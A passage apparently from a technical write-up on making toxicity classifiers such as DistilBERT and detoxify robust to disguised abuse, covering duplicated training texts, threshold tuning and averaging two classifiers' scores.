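Adding one copy of each text gave DistilBERT nearly all of its improvement on ordinary text, although these copies made up less than 1% of the added examples. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few texts, and part of it may be chance variation between training runs. Repeating the texts mainly reduced false alarms on altered harmless comments, but it also lowered detoxify's clean F1 by 0.6 points and its AUC from 0.975 to 0.973. These drops are small but consistent with overfitting to the repeated texts. A few thousand more altered harmless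 comments would probably be more useful than further copies, but they are slow to find.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the retrained classifier's threshold reduces false flags without further training. A developer can decide how many false flags the moderators can handle, find the threshold that produces that number on ordinary text, and measure how much disguised abuse the classifier still catches.

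Suppose the developer in the earlier example raises the retrained classifier's threshold until it flags 155 harmless messages in 10,000, as the original did, instead of 380. Recall on disguised abuse falls from 65% to 50% (an invented figure). Retraining has still helped, because the classifier catches more disguised abuse than the original with the same number of false flags. If recall had fallen to the original's level, the apparent gain in robustness would have come entirely from flagging more messages.

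The threshold should be chosen on data that contains toxic and harmless texts in their natural proportions. If half of the texts in the data are toxic, the threshold will usually be too low for a site where 1% are, because the data contains too few harmless texts to show how many false flags to expect.

### Averaging two classifiers

Developers can average the scores of an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one instead of relying on a single classifier for both ordinary and disguised text. Suppose the ordinary classifier gives a harmless comment a toxicity score of 0.1 and the adversarially trained one wrongly gives it 0.6. The average is 0.35, so with a threshold of 0.5 the comment stays up. If the two classifiers give a disguised insult 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the ensemble flags it.

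The method fails when the ordinary classifier is confidently wrong. If it gives the disguised insult only 0.05, the average drops to 0.475 and the insult is not flagged. Attack programs with access to the ordinary classifier's scores search for such texts. Giving the retrained classifier more weight would catch more of these texts but bring back some of its false flags.

None of the results in the table comes from such a pair, so the benefit to clean performance is still a prediction. Bespalov and colleagues use "ensemble" to mean a single classifier trained on examples from several attacks.
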